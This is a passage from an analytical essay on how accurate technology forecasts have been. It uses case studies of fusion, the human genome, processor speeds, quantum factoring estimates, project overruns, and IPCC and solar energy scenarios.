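Muehlhauser adds that the forecasters had little reason to try hard, since as far as he could tell nobody connected with even the most famous exercises ever went back to check the forecasts. He also finds the random-guess baselines in both Fye and colleagues' study and the 2018 audit unconvincing. Nobody assigned methods to questions at random, so a difference in accuracy between two methods may only reflect the questions they were used for. If demographers extrapolate and economists build scenarios, extrapolation will look more accurate in an audit because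 populations are easier to predict than economies. Mullins's figures are consistent with this. Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate of any subject, at 18%, and just over half of them came from scenarios.

### Why computing stands out

Accuracy also varies widely by subject in audits that cover only technology. In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Judges later rated fewer than half of the forecasts both good and timely. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, broke the list down by field and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Mullins's 2018 audit included forecasts from the same book, and 12 of the 32 she verified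 succeeded.

Albright's explanation is that computing and communications already had sustained trends in 1967. Capabilities were rising and costs falling steadily, and lower costs let more people experiment, which helped keep the trends going. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, found a similar pattern in 1990s forecasts of military technology for about 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high, and higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects, such as moving troops or destroying targets.

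Three different collections of forecasts agree about computing, which makes the pattern more believable than most findings in this literature. Their agreement is not fully independent, since all three cover the same few decades of rapid progress in electronics. Muehlhauser also counts all three among the studies with the weaknesses he describes. Forecasters who predict computers well may still be wrong about what people will do with them. A forecaster can be right about the price of a calculation in 2000 and wrong about whether machines will understand speech by then, because the second forecast also requires guessing how many calculations the task takes.

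### Methods are not routes

No audit in this group records whether a forecast followed one way of building a technology or several. Mullins and her colleagues coded the method, horizon, subject and place of origin, among other things. A "model" in their data might estimate the cost of a single reactor design or simulate competition among a dozen energy sources, and an "expert" might have had one approach in mind or all of them. The gap between 49% and 31% therefore does not directly measure how single-pathway forecasts compare with scenarios and multi-pathway methods.

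The evidence closest to a direct comparison comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected some 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, mostly about politics and economics. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* recounts that he divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who applied one analytical tool to many subjects and were unusually sure of themselves, and "foxes", who used many tools and hedged. The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better than guessing and sometimes beat a simple rule of predicting more of the same.

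Tetlock's warning about hedgehogs' confidence also applies to forecasters who consider a single pathway, but those forecasters are not necessarily hedgehogs. A fox could use six different tools to estimate the cost of the same stem-cell plant and still consider only one route. Most of Tetlock's published results also covered only one to five years, and his experts were predicting elections and growth rates, not inventions.

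The same review reports that in three forecasting competitions run by Spyros Makridakis, combinations of methods were on average more accurate than the methods they combined. This is good evidence for averaging the forecasts of different methods, but not for averaging the dates of rival routes to a technology, which arrives as soon as one route succeeds. If one method dates a technology to 2040 and another to 2060, their average is 2050. But if 2040 and 2060 are the median dates for two independent routes, the technology's median date is earlier than 2040, and a forecast of 2050 is too late.

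### How far cost trends can miss

Many costed routes depend on a trend in cost. Researchers can test forecasts of these trends much more reliably than they can audit predictions in old books, because they have long price series and can run hindcasts, which apply a forecasting rule to past data and compare its output with what happened next. Hindcasts don't require anyone to interpret vague wording, and they apply the same rule to every technology.

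In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) tested cost forecasts for 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock. They estimated the constant by averaging m past yearly changes, then extended the trend τ years ahead.

Her forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive in each of the τ years, and if each has variance K², together they contribute τK². She has also misjudged the slope, because the shocks in her data did not average out exactly. The variance of an average of m shocks is K²/m. An error in the slope is multiplied by τ by the end of the forecast, so its variance is multiplied by τ². Adding the two gives

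variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

Farmer and Lafond then extend this to allow for shocks that are correlated from year to year. When they scaled the errors from their hindcasts by the resulting formula, the errors for different technologies and horizons followed roughly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore use the formula to work out how wide her range should be before anyone knows the outcome.

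Suppose the stem-cell forecaster, who expected her costs to halve every five years, got that halving time from five years of data. Suppose also that K is 0.1, so a typical year's cost is about 10% off the trend. For a 20-year forecast, the bracketed term is 20 + 400/5, or 100. Its square root is 10, so the standard deviation of the log cost is 10 × 0.1, or 1, which is a factor of 2.7 in the cost of the plant. At her expected rate of decline, costs take about seven years to fall by that factor.

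Four fifths of that variance comes from the slope. With 40 years of data, the bracket falls to 30 and the error in the date falls to about four years. A long price series therefore makes the date much more precise, but a technology that does not exist yet seldom has one. The seven-year error also excludes uncertainty about the plant's starting cost, the biology and rival routes.

The model's errors are symmetrical by construction, so it can't show whether real cost forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, tested this for six energy technologies. They collected forecasts from expert surveys, generated others from four models using only the data available at the time, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges from the 5th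 to the 95th percentile were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies.

Both groups nevertheless underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that public policy and market forces changed the energy sector in ways neither group had foreseen. Six technologies from one sector, over a period when governments were pushing hard for cheap clean energy, are weak evidence for a general rule. But anyone who had used these forecasts to predict when a technology would reach a given price would mostly have predicted too late a date, even with no rival route involved. A technology's early arrival alone doesn't show that the forecaster overlooked another way of building it, because the route she followed may have become cheap faster than she expected.

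## How have forecasts built on one costed route turned out?

The audits don't record which forecasts followed a single route, so evidence about those forecasts has to come from individual cases. Fusion power, the human genome, processor speed and code-breaking by quantum computer are four well-documented cases. They were chosen to show different mechanisms, so the number that ran late doesn't show how often such forecasts run late in general.

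### Fusion power

A fusion reactor would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, which requires holding a gas at about 100 million degrees. In July 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, a plan for doing this with magnets. ERDA favoured the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber, and costed a series of machines. A test reactor would burn fusion fuel from 1981, a prototype would follow later in that decade, and an experimental reactor would produce net electricity by the early 1990s. A demonstration power station would open in 1998.

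The 1998 date came from one of five schedules, which ERDA called Logics. Each assumed a different level of funding, and the costs covered the period from fiscal year 1978 to the opening of the demonstration plant.

| Schedule | Funding | Demonstration plant | Total cost (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | None given |
| Logic II | Moderate growth, new projects wait for money | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
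| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request met at once | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic II takes 12 years longer than Logic IV and costs more in total, because each extra year adds another year of running costs. Its appeal was that it cost less in any one year.

ERDA built its plan around one route, the tokamak, but also allowed for uncertain research results and included fallbacks. Under Logic III, a tokamak plant could open in 1995 if results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. If tokamaks stalled, a magnetic mirror, which traps the gas between two strong fields, might be ready by 2004, and other designs by 2007.

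US spending on fusion after 1978 fell well short of even Logic II, the slowest schedule with a date. Logic II required about $5.8 billion in 1978 dollars between 1978 and 1990, or roughly $11 billion at 1990 prices. By the end of fiscal year 1990, the United States had spent about $11 billion in 1990 dollars since its programme began in the 1950s, but that total includes a quarter of a century of work before the plan. In 1996, Congress cut the annual budget by about a third.

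No fusion demonstration plant had opened anywhere by late 2026. As unconditional predictions, the four dates were already 21 to 36 years too early. But each depended on funding that Congress did not provide, so the conditional forecasts remain untested. Only Logic I's condition came close to being met, and under Logic I a practical system "might never be built". Almost any outcome would be consistent with that forecast, including events so far.

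The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton was one step that did receive its funding. ERDA expected it to operate in mid-1981, but it produced its first plasma in December 1982, about 18 months late on a five-year schedule. It did not burn the deuterium-tritium fuel it was designed for until 1993. If every later machine had also taken 30% longer than planned, the 1998 plant would have opened in about 2005 even with full funding. One machine is weak evidence for that figure, but its delay suggests that the schedule was optimistic about engineering as well as funding.

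The fallbacks gave little protection because they depended on the same budget as the main route, even though their physics was independent of it. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory finished a large mirror machine in 1986, and the government shut the machine down before it had run an experiment.

ERDA acknowledged that others would decide the need for fusion and its funding, and it assigned no probabilities to the five schedules. That was reasonable for a planning office asking Congress to choose among them, but people who quoted the 1998 date on its own were assuming that the funding would be provided.

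### The human genome

In April 1990 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE) published *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance*, their plan for mapping human DNA and reading its sequence of chemical letters. They estimated in the plan, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory keeps online, that the work would cost about $200 million a year for about 15 years, or $3 billion in total. Work began that October, which puts the expected finish in 2005.

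The agencies declared the Human Genome Project complete in April 2003, about two and a half years early. By their count, it had cost some $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, slightly less than planned. Unlike the fusion programme, it had a willing funder. Anderson reported early on in *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership* that the Bush administration wanted to raise annual funding from $53 million to $128 million and that Congress seemed ready to agree.

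The public project planned to map the genome first, divide it into large overlapping pieces whose positions were known, and then sequence each piece. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would skip the map. Using the whole-genome shotgun method, it would break all the DNA into small random fragments, sequence them, and use computers to work out how they overlapped. This risked errors because human DNA contains many long repeats, and a computer can easily join fragments from two different copies of a repeat. Celera said it could finish in three years for no more than $300 million.

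Competition from Celera's rival route was part of the reason the public project finished early. Five months after Celera's announcement, the public project published a new plan with a target of 2003, and both groups announced drafts in June 2000. But the public project was ahead of schedule long before it had a competitor. DOE recounts that the agencies had to revise their first five-year plan in 1993 "due to unexpected progress". The routes were also far from independent, since both groups used the same new model of automated sequencing machine and Celera used the public project's data in its own assembly. It is hard to say how much of the two and a half years to credit to competition, but the 1993 revision suggests that falling costs on the original route would have produced an early finish anyway.

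Whether the forecast was early depends on what counts as finished. The 2003 sequence covered about 92% of the genome and left out long repetitive stretches, especially around the middle of each chromosome, that the machines of the time could not read reliably. DOE's *Human Genome Project Timeline* lists the 2004 paper on the finished sequence as "Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome". Euchromatin is the part that contains most of the genes. An international consortium filled in nearly all the rest in 2022, using new machines that read much longer stretches at once (Nurk and colleagues, *The complete sequence of a human genome*).

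The 2005 forecast is more fairly judged by when most biologists got what they needed, which was 2003, than by when the whole genome was sequenced. NHGRI, the NIH institute that led the project, describes its goal as "eventually determining the sequence of all 3.2 billion letters". The 2005 date was about 17 years too early for that goal, but "eventually" sets no deadline. Still, a route can reach most of its target ahead of time, 92% in this case, and then stop because the remainder needs a different technology.

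### Processor speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps the processor takes each second, and for decades raising it was the main way to make computers faster. The semiconductor industry published a shared forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), so that chip makers and equipment suppliers could plan together. Its costed route was to keep shrinking transistors, because smaller ones switch faster.

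The 2001 edition, in the table that Kahng (2002) reproduces, projected a rise from 1.7 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles per second) in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007, a doubling every three years. It projected 5.2 GHz for 2005, higher than the 4.15 GHz that Design & Reuse, a trade website, reports from the previous edition. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a book chapter written when the fastest chips ran slightly above 3 GHz, also forecast a steep rise, to 10 GHz within five years.

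The forecast was accurate at first. The roadmap projected 3.1 GHz for 2003 and 4.0 GHz for 2004, and Intel sold 3.2 GHz and 3.8 GHz chips in those years. Clock speeds then stopped rising. Intel cancelled its 4 GHz chip in 2004, and in 2007 its fastest desktop processors ran at about 3 GHz, less than half the projected speed. IBM reached 4.7 GHz that year in an expensive server chip. In 2024 Intel sold a desktop chip that could briefly run at 6.2 GHz, still below the projection for 2007.

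The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

When engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size, capacitance falls to 0.7, voltage can fall to 0.7, and frequency can rise by a factor of 1/0.7. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7), or 0.49, of its former power. Twice as many fit into the same area, so the chip runs no hotter and the clock is about 40% faster. In the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at lower voltages leak current when switched off. With the voltage fixed, each transistor uses 0.7 × (1/0.7), or 1, times its former power, so fitting twice as many into the same area doubles the heat from each square centimetre.

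Meanwhile, transistors shrank faster than planned. Semiconductor Digest reported that the industry reached the 130-nanometre generation in 2001, a year ahead of the 1999 roadmap, and expected the next one two years early. The clock forecast failed because the link between transistor size and speed did not hold, so a forecaster who checked only transistor size, the roadmap's main input, would have thought the forecast was safe. The roadmap's editions from 2001 to 2005 gave reasons why clock speeds would grow more slowly than before, but the roadmap did not include the limit on power among them until 2007. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) also conceded that earlier editions had rested on an "unstated assumption" that technology only had to keep advancing straight ahead.

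Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. How well this replaces a faster clock depends on the work. If a share p of a task can be split among n cores, the task runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n),

a result known as Amdahl's law. To match a 6.7 GHz chip, cores running at 3 GHz must speed the task up by a factor of about 2.25. If 90% of the task can be split, three cores are enough. If only half can be split, the speed-up never reaches 2 with any number of cores.

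The projection of clock speed was therefore badly wrong, while a forecast of total calculations per second would have done much better for work that is easy to split across cores. Adding cores raised total calculations but not clock speed, which was a feature of the old route and not something users wanted for its own sake. When a forecast's target is specific to one route, progress on other routes can't make the forecast more accurate.

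### Breaking RSA-2048 with a quantum computer

RSA-2048 is a widely used form of encryption that an attacker could break by finding the two prime factors of a 617-digit number. Ordinary computers can't do this in any practical time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large enough quantum computer do it. Researchers have since estimated the resources this route would require, usually by counting physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Qubits make frequent errors, so most designs combine hundreds of physical qubits into a single reliable "logical" qubit.

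Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking 2048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, lowered the estimate to less than one million, with a running time of less than a week. He kept the same hardware assumptions: a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, and an error-correction cycle of one microsecond.

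The saving came from better algorithms and better storage. The 2019 design used more than 6,000 logical qubits, and the new one needs about 1,400 at its peak. Gidney puts the 1,280 that are idle most of the time into dense storage, which takes 430 physical qubits each, or 550,400 in all. The 131 in active use take 1,352 each, or 177,112, and a working area takes another 170,352. The total is 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounds up to a million. If the idle qubits also took 1,352 each, the machine would need about 2.1 million physical qubits.

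However, the new design runs for much longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, while 897,864 qubits for the estimated five days is about 107 million. The number of qubits fell by a factor of 22, but qubit-hours fell by only a third. The drop in qubits matters more for a forecast if qubits are hard to build but easy to run for longer, which seems to be the situation now.

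Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. Within a year, other researchers had changed those assumptions. In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) allowed links between qubits that are not neighbours, which permits more efficient error correction. They estimated that the job would take fewer than 100,000 qubits running for about a month. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a machine that uses individual atoms as qubits. It could do the job with 11,000 to 14,000 qubits over a period of years, or with about 102,000 in 97 days.

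The lowest estimate for an attack lasting only days comes from the French company Alice & Bob, which builds "cat qubits" that suppress one of the two main types of error. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut* (2026) gives the figure as 22,593 qubits, and notes that the analysis has not been peer reviewed and that the company has an obvious interest in the result. The design assumes that a cat qubit goes about 100 years between errors of the suppressed type. The company has achieved 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. An interval of one hour would raise the requirement to only about 45,000 qubits.

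| Year and hardware | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, grid with neighbour links | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025, the same | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| 2026, grid with longer links | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| 2026, neutral atoms | 102,000 | 97 days |
| 2026, cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.1 days |

Only the top two rows share a set of assumptions, so the table exaggerates how far the number of qubits needed for any one design has fallen. That number also depends on the hardware's speed. Webster and colleagues calculate that their own design would need 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month on hardware with a cycle a thousand times slower, which is typical of neutral atoms. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) argues that several hundred thousand qubits would be a better balance, partly because the most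 compact error-correcting codes are slow to decode. A low qubit count can also leave out some of the hardware. PostQuantum, a website on quantum security, describes a design whose processor has only 13,436 qubits but which keeps almost all its data in a separate quantum memory that would also have to be built.

Even so, falling requirements can change a forecast by many years. Suppose the largest useful quantum computer has 500 qubits in 2026 and the number doubles every two years. Computers would reach 20 million qubits in about 2057, one million in 2048 and 100,000 in 2041. A forecaster who extended the hardware trend perfectly but kept the 2019 requirement of 20 million would predict a date about 15 years later than one who used 100,000.

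Each of these estimates shows that a certain number of qubits would be enough if its assumptions hold, so it is an upper bound on the requirement, and a better design can only lower it. It does not set a latest date for building such a machine. Cain and colleagues write that the most advanced processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits, and although physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, they have not yet computed with it. Large machines may turn out to have more errors than small ones, or funders may lose patience. The outcome is not yet known, and so far the only clear error is that the published requirements were too high.

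In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson thinks quantum computers will probably break elliptic-curve encryption slightly before RSA-2048, because elliptic-curve keys are shorter. An estimate for RSA-2048 alone may therefore give too late a date for when quantum computers first threaten encryption.

Gidney's use of his estimate is appropriate for a soft bound. He supports a US government proposal to discourage vulnerable encryption after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. He doesn't expect a machine large enough to break this encryption by 2030, but he would rather not have security depend on slow progress.

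### How much planned projects overrun

Two of these four plans ran late, and research on projects with a single plan suggests that they usually do. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a project to go roughly as planned even when similar projects have usually taken longer. People who plan a task imagine the steps and add up the time, but seldom start from how long similar tasks took.

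Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would submit their final-year theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average, and 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 55 days on average, longer than even their average worst-case estimate, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

Bent Flyvbjerg has collected most of the comparable data for construction. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion. Almost nine out of ten projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

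Schedule overruns matter more than cost overruns for forecasting dates. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined 245 large dams in *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (2014). Eight in ten finished late, and the average dam took 44% longer than planned. Costs were 96% over budget on average, but the median overrun was 27%, because a minority of dams with very large overruns raised the mean. Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds met both their budget and their schedule.

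An overrun of 44% is very close to the 46% that would cancel the effect of one independent rival in the earlier example of two equal routes. The match is a coincidence, since the example was invented, but it does show that realistic overruns can offset the effect of a realistic number of rival routes.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, dispute the size of the overruns because Flyvbjerg compares final costs with estimates made at the decision to build, before the design is settled. Overruns are much smaller when measured from the signing of the construction contract. But the earlier baseline is more relevant to forecasting, because someone predicting decades ahead when a technology will arrive has no contract or detailed design.

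### Are inventions different from construction projects?

A more serious objection is that, unlike an invention, a dam can't be delivered by someone else using a different route, so data on dams reflect delays but never the benefit of rivals. Dams also don't get cheaper while their promoters wait, the way sequencing did. And promoters may deliberately understate costs to win approval, which Flyvbjerg thinks explains much of the cost overruns in transport projects. ERDA had a similar motive in 1976, but an independent forecaster may not.

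Because of these differences, a construction overrun should be applied only to the construction part of a forecast. The stem-cell forecaster expects to wait 20 years for costs to fall. If building the plant is then expected to take another five years, a 44% overrun on construction moves the opening from year 25 to about year 27. Applying the overrun to all 25 years would give year 36, which is wrong because the wait for costs to fall is not a construction project.

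Cost overruns also matter less when costs are falling quickly. Flyvbjerg and Gardner put the average overrun for nuclear power stations at 120%. With the same overrun, the stem-cell plant would cost 2.2 times the estimate, but because its cost halves every five years, the cost would fall to the original estimate after less than six more years. For a technology whose cost never falls, the same overrun could make it permanently too expensive.

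Unlike dam builders, inventors often don't know whether their route will work, so their delays should be longer if anything. The best evidence comes from plants that use a process for the first time, which lie between inventing and building. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND Corporation study of 44 chemical and energy plants, found that estimates made during research and development averaged only about half the final cost. Untried technology was one of the main causes of the error. At the opposite extreme, Flyvbjerg and Gardner find that solar farms overrun by about 1% on average because builders repeat the same small unit thousands of times.

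The construction data therefore probably underestimate delay in the part of a forecast that covers building something new, and are irrelevant to the part that covers waiting for it to become affordable. They also can't show how often a rival succeeds first.

### Which conditions held

The table applies the three conditions for an upper bound to the four cases.

| Case | Did the route work? | Was the costing complete? | Did someone pay? | Direction of the error |
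|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Unknown | Doubtful: the first machine ran late | No | Too early, but the conditional forecast is untested |
| Human genome | Yes for 92%, no for the rest | Yes for the 2003 standard | Yes | About 2.5 years too late, or 17 years too early for the full sequence |
| Processor clock speed | No, after about 2004 | No: it missed the limit on heat | Yes | Too early: the 2007 speed was still out of reach in 2024 |
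| Breaking RSA-2048 | Yes in theory, unproven in hardware | Too high for qubits, uncertain for the rest | Not yet known | Open: the required number of qubits was too high |

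## How have scenario sets turned out?

The forecasts for fusion, the genome, processors and quantum computers each gave a figure that could prove wrong. If a scenario set has no probabilities, an evaluator can only check whether the outcome fell within, above or below its range. Climate researchers have done this for three decades of emissions scenarios.

### Emissions

The IPCC's reports since 1990 have used four successive sets of scenarios. Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*, compared each set with actual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry, which grew by about 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2018.

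| Set and year of publication | Scenarios | Period checked | Where actual emissions lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 (1990) | 4 | 1990–2018 | Just above the whole range after 2000 |
| IS92 (1992) | 6 | 1990–2018 | Inside, close to the middle |
| SRES (2000) | 6 | 1990–2018 | Inside, close to the "sustainability" scenarios |
| SSP baselines (2017) | 5 | 2005–2018 | Inside, towards the low end |

Emissions grew slightly faster than in the highest of the 1990 set's four scenarios. That scenario had them growing by 1.7% a year from 1985 to 2020, and the actual figure was about 1.8%. Two of the four scenarios assumed policies to cut emissions, and the highest would have counted as a middle-of-the-road scenario in the later sets.

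The three hits out of four are closer to one test than to four, because all four sets are compared with the same history. Much of that history was over when the later sets appeared. SRES was published in 2000, when its modellers could already see most of the 1990s, and nearly all of the period for the SSPs had passed by 2017. Pedersen and colleagues note that the low end of the range moved up from set to set, perhaps because modellers were taking account of what had already happened. Only the sets from 1990 and 1992 had almost the whole period ahead of them, and one of those two missed.

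The scenarios also run to 2100, when their emissions range from about 3 billion to about 35 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Most of that spread develops after 2018. Morgan, in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, attributes the growing uncertainty at longer horizons partly to changes in energy technology and its costs. These changes have had little time to affect emissions so far.

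Most scenarios had emissions growing too fast in the rich countries of the OECD and too slowly everywhere else, and these errors cancelled out in the global total. The scenarios were less accurate about technology than about total emissions. Energy from sources other than fossil fuels grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2017, while all six of the 1992 scenarios had it growing faster, by 2.8% to 4.9%. Nuclear power in particular did worse than most scenarios assumed. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can produce an accurate result for the wrong reasons.

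How accurate a scenario set looks also depends on when it is evaluated. Emissions ran between the medium and high scenarios from 1999 to 2012, and critics complained that the ranges were too low. Growth then fell below 1% a year from 2013 to 2016, which brought emissions back to the middle of the range. In a companion paper, *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range*, Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues cite these swings to argue that scenario sets should stay wide.

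### Inside the range but near its edge

Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2021), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, reached a harsher conclusion from a shorter period. They looked only at baseline scenarios, which assume no new climate policy. Between 2005 and 2017, emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines that modellers had submitted for the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, and more slowly than in 73% of the SSP baselines.

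The two papers agree that emissions stayed inside the range but differ over how much it matters where in the range they fell. On the emissions figure alone, Pedersen and colleagues have the better case. Suppose we set aside the earlier warning about counting scenarios and treat each baseline as equally likely. The outcome would then lie at the 17th percentile, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see a result at least that far from the median about one time in three.

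The evidence for a bias is stronger in the parts of the calculation. Burgess and colleagues split emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per dollar of income × CO2 per unit of energy.

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add, so an evaluator can see how much each one contributed to the gap. The gap came mostly from income per person, which grew more slowly than the full range of SSP baselines in every region. In the developing regions with the largest errors, projected growth was too high by roughly one to three percentage points a year, which over 12 years makes projected income 13% to 43% too high.

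The recession of 2008–2009 explains most of the error in rich countries but little of it elsewhere. A more general cause is that the SSP modellers took their near-term growth figures largely from the International Monetary Fund, whose forecasts have tended to be too high, partly because forecasters rarely allow for recessions. The five SSPs differ widely on trade, inequality and fossil fuels, but for the first decade or so they relied heavily on the same economic forecast, so adding a sixth scenario would not have helped unless that forecast was changed.

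The baselines were conditional on governments doing nothing new about the climate, and governments did act. ERDA could similarly defend its fusion schedules by saying that their conditions weren't met. This defence is weaker for the baselines, because slow income growth accounts for most of the gap up to 2017, but it will become stronger if policy accounts for more of the gap in future.

### Solar power

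The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments, publishes a yearly energy outlook. For much of the 2010s, the outlook contained three main scenarios that differed in how much climate policy governments adopt. In edition after edition, the central scenario projected that the amount of solar capacity built each year would stay roughly level or rise slowly. Annual additions actually rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 400 in 2024. By 2020, the world had more solar capacity than any of the three scenarios in the 2010 outlook had projected for that year. Burgess and colleagues note that the IEA and other energy agencies have also underestimated the growth of wind and the decline of coal.

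An invented example shows how several scenarios can all miss together. Suppose builders add 10 gigawatts of capacity this year, and a team writes three scenarios in which they add 10, 12 or 15 gigawatts every year. After ten years, the scenarios reach totals of 100, 120 and 150 gigawatts. If additions instead start at 10 gigawatts and grow by 25% a year, the total is 333 gigawatts. The three scenarios differ in how much is added each year, but they all assume that the amount stays constant over the ten years.

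The IEA's scenarios are conditional too. One assumes that existing policies continue, so part of the error comes from subsidies and targets that governments added later. But solar also became cheap faster than modellers expected, which affects every scenario, whatever policies it assumes. In the IPCC's collections, Burgess and colleagues found that the high-emissions baselines greatly overestimated the cost of solar relative to coal.

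A large collection of scenarios gives little protection against an error like this. The IPCC accepted 1,184 scenarios for its Fifth Assessment, including those with climate policies. If most of the teams behind such a collection overestimate the cost of solar, adding more teams that do the same makes the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, argues that too many of the scenarios for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment still have low solar growth. He compiled 120 historical records of how technologies spread and found that growth typically follows a lopsided S-shape. Fitting such curves to a young technology usually underestimates its eventual ceiling, even after 30% of the growth has happened, and he developed a correction for this. A forecasting model based on the historical records gave a median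 forecast for solar output of about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, more than in nearly all the Sixth Assessment scenarios.

This compares the scenarios with another forecast, so it doesn't yet show that they were wrong. The thesis gives a 90% range for solar of 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours, a 36-fold spread that leaves room for a disappointing result. For wind, Wagenvoort's median of about 5,000 terawatt-hours is below many of the scenarios. If he is right about both, the modellers were too cautious about solar and too hopeful about wind, which would be hard to explain by a general bias against renewables.

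Shared assumptions can come from a single author as easily as from a common model. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, reviewed a forecast he had written in 2010. In all four of its scenarios, he had assumed that governments would be willing to act on climate change by 2020, even if their actions caused new problems. He concludes that he makes this mistake repeatedly because he wants to believe that institutions will behave responsibly. The forecast's more pessimistic elements, such as declining trust in governments, proved more accurate.

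### The 1997 book "2025"

Scenarios about technology in general are harder to check. One of the few with a detailed scorecard is *2025: Scenarios of US and Global Society Reshaped by Science and Technology* (1997), by the futurists Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines. Despite its title, the book is a single forecast rather than a set of alternative scenarios. It was publicised as an "integrated forecast" written in the form of a history, and Hines recalls that the 18 organisations paying for the work insisted on a single best shot. Its record is therefore evidence of how well scenario writers forecast, but can't show whether a range of futures would have contained the outcome.

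In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines scored 107 of the book's assumptions in 2009, 16 years before the target date. He rated 71 of them (66%) "on track", 24 as needing a boost, eight as coming soon and four as already happening. More than a dozen other futurists scored the same list and averaged 3.42 on a five-point scale, against his 4.05. He and the other futurists disagreed most about global management and international tensions, where he thought they were too influenced by current events.

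His scale has no rating for a failed forecast. The lowest accuracy rating, "needs a boost", means that a development is behind schedule but still plausible. He also gave forecasts the benefit of the doubt. For example, he rated the forecast that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level as on track, while conceding that it wouldn't happen if present trends continued.

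Hines compares his 66% with an earlier review by Edward Cornish, the founder of a futurists' society, who found that 23 of 34 forecasts from 1967 (68%) had come true after 30 years. The two figures measure different things, because Cornish judged forecasts after the event, while Hines was guessing which forecasts would come true. Hines's figure also leaves out forecasts that had already come true or soon would, and including them raises it to 78%.

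Washingtonian's *In 1994, the World Future Society Predicted Life in 2025* (2025) reviewed a report by Coates whose wording closely matches the list that Hines scored. The magazine picked out successes and failures without counting them all, so its review is only a partial check. The table pairs its verdicts with Hines's ratings of the matching items.

| Forecast for 2025 | Hines in 2009 | Washingtonian in 2025 |
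|---|---|---|
| Worldwide broadband, communication from anywhere | Already happening | Right |
| People computer literate and computer dependent | Already happening | Right |
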